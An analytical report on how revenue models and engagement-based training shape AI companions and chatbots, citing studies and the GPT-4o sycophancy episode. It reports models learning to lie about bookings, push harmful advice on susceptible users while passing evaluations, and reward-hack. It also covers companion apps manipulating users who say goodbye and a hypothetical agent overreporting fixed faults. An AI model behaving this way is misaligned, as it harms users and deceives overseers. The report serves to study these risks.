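A flat fee may not reward long hours of use, but it gives a company a strong reason to want users who are too attached to cancel. Suppose a subscriber to a companion app brings in $7 a month and costs $2.90 a month to serve. If the app had a constant churn of 41% a year, the estimated rate for ChatGPT, the average subscriber would stay for about 23 months and contribute about $95 over that time. At 20% a year, they would stay for about 54 months and contribute about $220. A heavy free user would contribute only about $6 a year, even if computing became 13 times cheaper.

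Attachment to GPT-4o seems to have been unplanned. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath interviewed Nick Turley of OpenAI in August 2025, a week after the company had replaced the model. Heath quoted users who said they had lost their only friend overnight. Turley was surprised by how strongly people felt, called such friendships "a side effect" and said the company hadn't set out to keep people in the product. But OpenAI was already restoring GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Turley said it would also make the new model warmer. ChatGPT use was growing, so OpenAI wasn't trying to stop a general decline. Just by responding to customers' complaints, OpenAI had made the attachment part of a paid plan and an influence on the next model.

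### The case for trusting subscriptions

Subscribers can cancel any month, so the company has to keep giving them a reason to stay. If they discover that a companion flattered them to sell gifts, they may cancel and warn others. A company that expects to last for decades gains more from its reputation than from one more purchase. Subscriptions also make the user the customer, whereas an advertiser pays to influence the user and may want something the user would be better off without.

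Turley made this argument for OpenAI, saying the company had no particular incentive to maximise time in the product because people used it for free and subscribed if they liked it. He also warned that making decisions to improve short-term metrics usually ruins a product.

Trust may be especially important for a companion, because it works better when users confide in it, and users who suspect a sales motive may hold back. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if advertising were introduced. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted an assistant less when a product they had asked about carried an advertising label.

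*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that decides before each answer whether to include an advertisement. It should include one only when the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one, which makes the user more likely to stay and to subscribe. In the paper's simulations, heavy advertising earned more at first but then drove users away and slowed subscription growth, and removing the advertisements later didn't fully repair the damage. Competition strengthened the case for leaving them out, because users could easily switch.

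The result depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions that repeated advertisements drive users away and that good answers keep them, which the simulations can't test. The main version of their model also treats a subscription as permanent, although they report that their main arguments still hold when subscribers can cancel. The model doesn't cover flattery, which is much harder for users to notice than advertisements.

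Competition may not make products less habit-forming. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a company whose rival switches to extremely addictive content. The rival's users stay longer in each session but come back less often. The first company may still respond by showing fewer advertisements, giving up profit to win more of people's time, and can end up with more use than before. Competition can reduce advertising in both models, but neither implies that products become less habit-forming.

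A company's source of income can also change. ChatGPT began showing advertisements six months after Turley's interview. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenAI initially let free users turn them off if they accepted fewer messages a day, which tied how much they could use the product to whether they saw advertisements. OpenAI may still have good reasons not to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT, but Turley's reason, that it earned money only from subscriptions, no longer applies.

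The trust argument is strongest when users can recognise bad treatment, lose little by leaving and have somewhere better to go. Someone who uses a companion app for detective stories, for example, will notice if the stories become padded or full of sales pitches, and will try another app.

Dependent users are the hard case because they don't leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a lonely person whose time elsewhere is worth half as much as in the earlier example (W = 0.5) would put up with sessions averaging up to 20 messages before quitting the product, twice the earlier limit. If the companion also displaced friends, W would fall further, and staying would seem even more sensible. The company would see excellent retention and perhaps excellent reviews. Yet a housebound person who talks to the companion for four hours a day and calls it the best part of the day might be right. The company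 could therefore be unable to tell from retention, hours and satisfaction whether the product is helping someone or isolating them.

These users can also bring in more revenue than those who leave in disgust. If the top tenth of payers spend $50 a month and the rest about $5.60, as in the earlier break-even example, keeping one heavy spender more than offsets losing eight ordinary ones. The threat of cancellation therefore protects dependent users only if their interests match those of people who are free to leave.

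### What business customers reward

According to Sacra, coding and agent products often charge by use, so the supplier earns more when the system does more work. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by February 2026, half of it from enterprises. A supplier paid by use can profit from long answers and repeated attempts, much as a companion app that sells messages profits from long chats. A fixed price per employee removes that incentive, but the supplier still has to persuade the customer to renew.

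A model can help win that renewal by pleasing the person who signs the contract. An executive who asks for an assessment of a plan may prefer one that supports it, even if criticism would be more useful to the staff who have to carry it out. A model can also overstate what it has finished. Suppose an agent asked to fix 20 faults fixes 17 but reports 20. If nobody checks, the customer is satisfied and the supplier gets credit for work it didn't do. Checking everything becomes more expensive as agents take on longer jobs.

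Still, businesses have more defences than a companion's user. Besides testing the work, they can compare suppliers on the same task and employ people whose job is to find mistakes. If an agent falsely claims to have fixed a fault, the fault will often reappear. Business buyers are also less likely to stay with a supplier out of affection. The commercial pressure towards honesty is therefore probably stronger in work that customers can verify, such as programming, than in companionship. In work that is harder to verify, such as strategic advice, it may be little stronger than in companionship.

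Some businesses also buy models to deal with the public. A shop might want an assistant that talks customers out of refunds, and a game company might want characters that keep children playing. The laboratory's customer is then the business, and a mistreated user has no contract with the laboratory to cancel. So a laboratory that gave up consumer revenue could still be paid to make models that manipulate consumers.

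### Revenue that hasn't arrived yet

Investors can create these incentives years before users or advertisers do. Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, according to Koebler. The valuation was roughly 140 times its yearly subscription revenue at the January 2024 rate. Investors were presumably paying mostly for its audience and what that audience might later spend. With no advertising yet, each extra hour of free conversation added to the company's losses, but long hours of use could still help it raise money.

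For a startup, the profit formula therefore needs another term for how much today's use adds to the value that investors expect. This could bring the advertising reversal forward. A company that expects its computing costs to fall below its advertising revenue within a year has a reason to lengthen conversations now, even though it still loses money on them, because users' habits may last.

Legal trouble can scare off investors, as it did at Character.AI. A company that needs their money therefore also has a reason to avoid harming its users, if it expects the harm to become public before the next funding round.

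## Does training on engagement or approval make models manipulate and deceive?

Training on users' approval seems to have made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, much more flattering than OpenAI intended. In experiments with simulated users, similar training made small models lie, encourage drug use and give their worst advice to the people most likely to accept it. There doesn't seem to be public evidence that a deployed frontier model has learned to do anything that extreme.

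### How a commercial signal gets into a model

A company can't easily train a model on revenue, because a renewal in March doesn't show which reply in January helped to bring it about. It needs a signal tied to a single reply, such as a thumbs-up, a request for a different answer, or whether the user wrote back. That signal reaches the model in four steps:

1. The company records which replies got the reaction it wants.
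2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that reaction. Users rate very few replies, but a reward model can score any number of them.
3. The chat model writes several replies to the same message, and the reward model scores each one.
4. A training program adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. It repeats this for a very large number of messages.

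This is a form of reinforcement learning. Many reward models learn from pairs of replies. They give each reply a score, r, and estimate the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The score reflects only how much people like a reply, whether because it's right or because it flatters them.

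Companies usually combine several scores when training models. Suppose a user has stopped speaking to their sister after a small quarrel and asks whether that was fair. A frank reply scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the total is helpfulness plus w times approval, the frank reply scores higher when w is below 0.4, and the flattering one scores higher when w is above 0.4. A small change in the weights can therefore lead a model to flatter users without anyone having asked for it.

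A company can also use commercial signals to choose between finished models. In an A/B test, it gives each version to a random group of users and compares the results. The test changes no weights and usually compares only a few versions, so it selects for those signals much less strongly than training on a million scored examples does. But it can still favour a version that happens to flatter users more, and the effect can build up if each winner becomes the starting point for the next version.

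### Chai rewarded replies that kept people talking

Chai's owner used a simple version of this method in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a 6-billion-parameter language model, tuned on novels, that wrote four replies to every message. A small reward model picked the one to send. The chat model's weights didn't change, so Chai could have removed the effect by switching off the reward model.

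The researchers trained three reward models to predict different things and tested each on new users for 30 days. The table compares the results with an app that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

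Of the three signals, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back. A company funded by advertising might still choose it, but one that sells subscriptions would do better with the others. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. Picking from 16 replies instead of four lengthened them by about 14% more, but roughly quadrupled the inference cost.

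Irvine and colleagues studied large groups of real users, but their paper is rough, with "X%" in place of some results. They measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, which can't show whether the winning replies were more manipulative or just better written.

### Models that picked out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users reward bad advice. Language models played the users, since using real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings.

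They used four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for harmful plans such as theft or drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** A travel-booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- **Advice.** Users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
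- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. That isn't very surprising, because the researchers had set up the users to reward them.

In a second, more worrying version of the therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users and gave harmful advice only to them. This earned the highest reward, since treating all users the same would have displeased one of the groups. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

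This kind of behaviour would be hard to find. On average, only two in 100 randomly chosen conversations would involve susceptible users. When Williams and colleagues gave the model standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training. Its written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because the model almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user.

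A companion app may have months of conversation from which to learn a user's character, even though real users don't come with a note describing it. This is an important difference from feedback by paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply and so can't tailor a trick to that person.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition between models instead of feedback on a single chatbot. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

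| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem rate before | Problem rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
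| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Problems became more frequent in most cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78 deaths.

The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and neater than this. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

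Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often, so competition doesn't always reward falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales. Part of that drop in accuracy may come from extra training of any kind, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Training the same models on randomly chosen pitches would help separate this effect from the effect of competition.

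El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the claim that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false ones.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users of its Meta AI assistant, using the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply as feedback (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week.

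The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three, but the weight on hearts varied.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight it sometimes said "bye" in every message, even when the user clearly hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A company hoping for long conversations would have got the opposite, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward.

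The replies also became more cheerful, and safety scores fell. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues reported nothing like the lies in the booking experiment, but these results suggest that approval is a poor measure of honesty in the conversations a companion company sells.

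A company can also train an existing model on approval without a frontier laboratory's budget. One round of such training used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one to two days, which would cost about $12,000 to $25,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

### Fifteen rounds of training for engagement

A later Meta project made engagement the main goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also picked training examples based on whether real users gave a thumbs-up and whether they wrote back within ten minutes.

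After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each. Seven increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and a 19.4% rise in depth (how much active users did).

The twelfth version failed. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 44% of the time. Depth fell by 2.9%, and the model began to use far more emojis. Training had raised the score without improving what the score was meant to predict, a problem known as reward hacking.

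Many of the other changes look like improvements. Characters broke their creators' instructions much less often, and unnecessary refusals to real users fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which could reflect more warmth, more flattery or both. A rise in engagement isn't by itself evidence of manipulation, because people also come back to a character that stays in role and doesn't lecture them.

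The social training seems to have made the model worse at other tasks. The last version before launch scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model. Its score on one programming test fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. A laboratory that wanted to both sell companionship and do frontier research would have good reason to use separate models.

### Why users reward flattery

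People seem to prefer flattering advice even when it makes their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 deployed models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Even when readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

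The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who got support:

- felt about 25% more in the right
- were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship
- rated the replies as better and trusted the model more
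- were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions

In another experiment, warning participants that the advice came from an AI didn't reduce its effect on their judgement, and neither did giving the advice a neutral, machine-like tone. Participants often called the supportive model "objective" or "fair", so many people may not notice the flattery they are rewarding.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference between conditions may therefore come from a dislike of criticism. The experiments also measured stated intentions after one conversation, and people who say they'd use a model again may not do so. Still, a company that trained on these participants' ratings would have rewarded the model that made them less willing to apologise.

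Conversation length may be a risky reward too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, and over 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

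These are correlations. Users who were already deeply involved may have prompted such messages and would have kept talking anyway. But a reward model also learns from correlations, so one trained on logs like these to predict conversation length could give high scores to declarations of love and false claims of feeling.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

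The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is like raising w in the earlier example.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for the model discouraged it. Users in A/B tests liked the new version, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision.

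*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. One called HH stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

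So the commercial signal probably affected the model twice, once through the thumbs ratings used for training and again through the choice of HH. It's hard to say how much each contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish the test results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who investigated HH blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

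Users began complaining almost immediately and posted examples of absurd praise, including encouragement for a café that would serve soggy cereal. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

That previous version, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman had acknowledged that the problem affected the last couple of updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The public backlash led OpenAI to withdraw the worst version within days, but a milder form of the sycophancy remained in the default model.

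GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating. In October, Nick Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months earlier, he had said that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise time in the product. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want people to return every day without wanting long sessions. OpenAI told the reporters that it aims for "healthy engagement" and treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but HH had also brought people back more often.

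### Can filters and counter-training fix it?

Filters help when the bad behaviour is easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, though no filter they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

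Mixing in ordinary safety training did less. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, the model still gave harmful advice in the therapy test. But the model scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer could have concluded the problem was under control.

Limiting the weight on approval seems more promising. In Meta's test, a weight of 0.1 on hearts lowered the helpfulness score by 4% instead of 16%, and the model didn't repeat its goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest going further by rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This might stop the needless goodbyes, but the helpfulness score comes from human annotators, who can also prefer flattery.

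Meta's character team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This guards only against high scores that don't lead to real engagement, so it wouldn't catch a manipulative habit that did bring people back.

OpenAI's remedy was to test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This addresses the April failure more directly. It also lets the people who run the tests reject a version that would improve the company's usage figures, which a laboratory short of money might find hard to accept.

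### Would long-term measures reward honesty?

Someone who takes bad advice because it was flattering may regret it later and stop trusting the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Chai's experiment offers some support, since the reward that produced the longest conversations did least for retention.

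Some users react against flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed it, stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. A companion company would lose these customers altogether, because it sells conversation. But these users may be more alert than most, since many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook flattery for objectivity.

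Long-term measures are also slow and hard to train on. A 30-day retention test takes at least 30 days, and each user has to stay on the same version. Han and colleagues found that signals such as retention were much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts were. Companies will probably keep training on quick signals and use retention only to choose between finished models.

Users may keep returning out of trust or dependence, so training on retention over longer periods could reward either. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and didn't see much more harm than with one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve. A company could instead ask users a month later how the advice turned out, and reward the replies they said had helped. This would still rely on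 users' judgement, but they would know more by then.

### What deployed models have been shown to do

There is strong evidence from real products that companies train on approval and engagement, and that this changes how their models talk. It can make them more flattering, as OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o shows. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy was common in all the major model families they tested, although they didn't investigate what caused it in each.

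Those families include Anthropic's Claude, whose maker gets most of its revenue from businesses, and open-weight models that anyone can download. Models can therefore become sycophantic even when their makers don't rely on consumer revenue. Paid annotators can reward agreement too. Relying on consumers may still make the problem worse, because it gives companies more reason to train on ratings and return visits, and because consumers supply the personal details a model would need to treat susceptible users differently.

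Only experiments with small models and simulated users have shown models telling seemingly deliberate lies to win approval, or targeting a small group of users with harmful advice. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, or may reward things that few people would. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would need to behave this way. They also found harmful behaviour in a model with 27 billion weights, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models, though a model of that size is still far from the frontier. A more capable model might spot susceptible users better, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

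Developers could test for such targeting by sending a deployed model the same request from pairs of invented users who differ only in how dependent or easily persuaded they seem. Outsiders could run some of these tests with new accounts, but only the company can check how its model treats people after months of real conversation.

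## What do companion products do to keep people talking, and what happens to those people?

Characters in popular companion apps often answer a goodbye by making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or refusing to let them go. These replies keep people talking a little longer. The effects of months of companionship are much less clear, because the trials have been short and lonely people may be more likely to want a companion in the first place.

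### Saying goodbye to six apps

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two co-authors tested six of the most-downloaded companion apps. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. About 12% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, included a farewell, as did 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Among very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

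In the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a preset goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two coders independently judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
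| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that leaves out Flourish. Including it would lower the figure to 31%. No real users sent the farewells, despite the summary's phrase "real farewells". But the apps' replies were genuine and came after only a few messages, so they seem to be ordinary behaviour rather than something that develops in long relationships.

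De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
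|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| A refusal to let the user leave | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| A complaint that it's too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that the character needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Another 3% of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments didn't test.

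According to the paper, manipulative replies raised engagement "by up to 14×". That figure is roughly right for the number of messages, which started very low, at about one for every four people. Time in the chat rose sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at a secret, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, so they were probably sending a quick protest. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite, sometimes comforting the chatbot. When the chatbot had hinted at a secret, everyone who wrote back was curious about it.

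In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic doesn't require an attached user. The hint also didn't make people significantly more likely to say they would quit, so a company that looked only at retention would have no reason to remove it.

The participants were paid volunteers using the chatbot for the first time, and nobody checked whether they would have come back the next day. A minute and a half is worth very little to a company by itself. If the chatbot did this every evening, users might get used to it, or they might return partly because of it.

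### Human help, human feelings and sales

Chatbots can also discourage people from turning to someone else. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests by reporters at the technology site Futurism. One Character.AI character took offence when the reporters said they wanted human help, and tried to dissuade them from contacting a suicide hotline. Other characters romanticised suicide in conversation, although their profiles advertised skill in "suicide prevention". The reporters were looking for dangerous characters, so their tests show that the company's safeguards failed but not how often.

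ChatGPT behaved quite differently in a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to label ChatGPT's messages. In text conversations, 23% of messages reminded users of the value of human connection, and 3% ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or wanted space. In a voice version instructed to be emotionally engaging, 14% ignored such signs. The researchers suggest that the voice may sometimes have cut people off before they finished speaking.

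In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues rated 100 leading models from 2023 to 2025 for "relationship-seeking", which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Another model assigned the scores, and the scale combines harmless jokes with false claims about having a life, so it can't show how often a chatbot pretends to be a person.

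Paradot's paywalled memories and Replika's pleased companion, both from Rauh and colleagues' review, are more direct evidence of selling at emotional moments. A farewell can also be a chance to sell. In an example from De Freitas and colleagues, a character mentions a selfie just as the user is leaving, which is also a sales pitch if the app charges for pictures.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

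Kirk and colleagues also ran the most informative trial of how a warmer chatbot affects people. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to extremely friendly. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

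People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100 compared with the cool ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only four points, partly because people had come to like the cool versions more. Yet the warm versions still made people:

- about 6 points sadder when conversations ended
- about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future
- no healthier emotionally or socially, on average, after a month

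The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary), with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. A large average benefit or harm from warmth is therefore very unlikely at that amount of use. People felt slightly better right after talking with a warm version, but this effect also faded.

Some participants fared worse than the average suggests. About 23% grew sadder about saying goodbye to the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discussed emotional topics.

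A company that tested only people's first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. It might still have a reason to make its models warmer, because engagement and attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately warm, somewhat warmer than the typical 2025 model, and fell when it was extremely warm.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported small advantages for voice. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

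People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and socialised less. In the first version, time spent had a regression coefficient of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence, so the link with dependence was stronger.

The participants' loneliness fell very slightly overall, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might have caused the change. OpenAI employees co-wrote the study, although its results weren't especially flattering to the company.

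A bigger problem is that people in this trial averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Colin Adams told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's active users averaged about 120 minutes a day. So we can't learn much from either large trial about the people who use companion apps most.

### Relief after a chat, and life without one

Companions can make people feel less lonely in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with one relieved loneliness about as well as talking with another person. They attribute the relief to feeling heard. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding of no benefit after a month, since a pleasant conversation can improve someone's evening without changing the rest of their life.

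In a newer experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. About half stopped for two weeks and the others for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

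About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the break they saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. They didn't report better mood or general well-being, and the time they spent working didn't change significantly.

The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, against $5.71 for the others. Dropout was also uneven. In the two-week group 86% finished, compared with 74% in the one-day group, though the researchers got similar results after adjusting for this. Repeating the experiment with heavy users of companion apps would be more relevant to companionship, but they might be much less willing to stop.

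### Why lonelier users don't settle the question

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link.

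A made-up example shows why. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely before any of them tries a companion. Half of the lonely people start using one, and so do 26% of the others. Suppose also that the companion ends loneliness for a fifth of its lonely users and harms nobody.

| | Companion users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 332 | 668 |
| Lonely before | 150 (45%) | 150 (22%) |
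| Lonely afterwards | 120 (36%) | 150 (22%) |

A survey taken afterwards would find the companion's users much lonelier than everyone else, even though the companion had only helped them. A companion that made people lonelier could produce the same result.

Other circumstances could cause both loneliness and companion use. Gallup found that young people with none of the kinds of friendship it asked about were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Someone without those friendships or such an adult might be lonely and also ask a chatbot for advice, without either causing the other.

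The finding about heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial has the same weakness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but people chose how much to use it. Someone having a bad month may use the chatbot more and also feel lonelier at the end of the trial.

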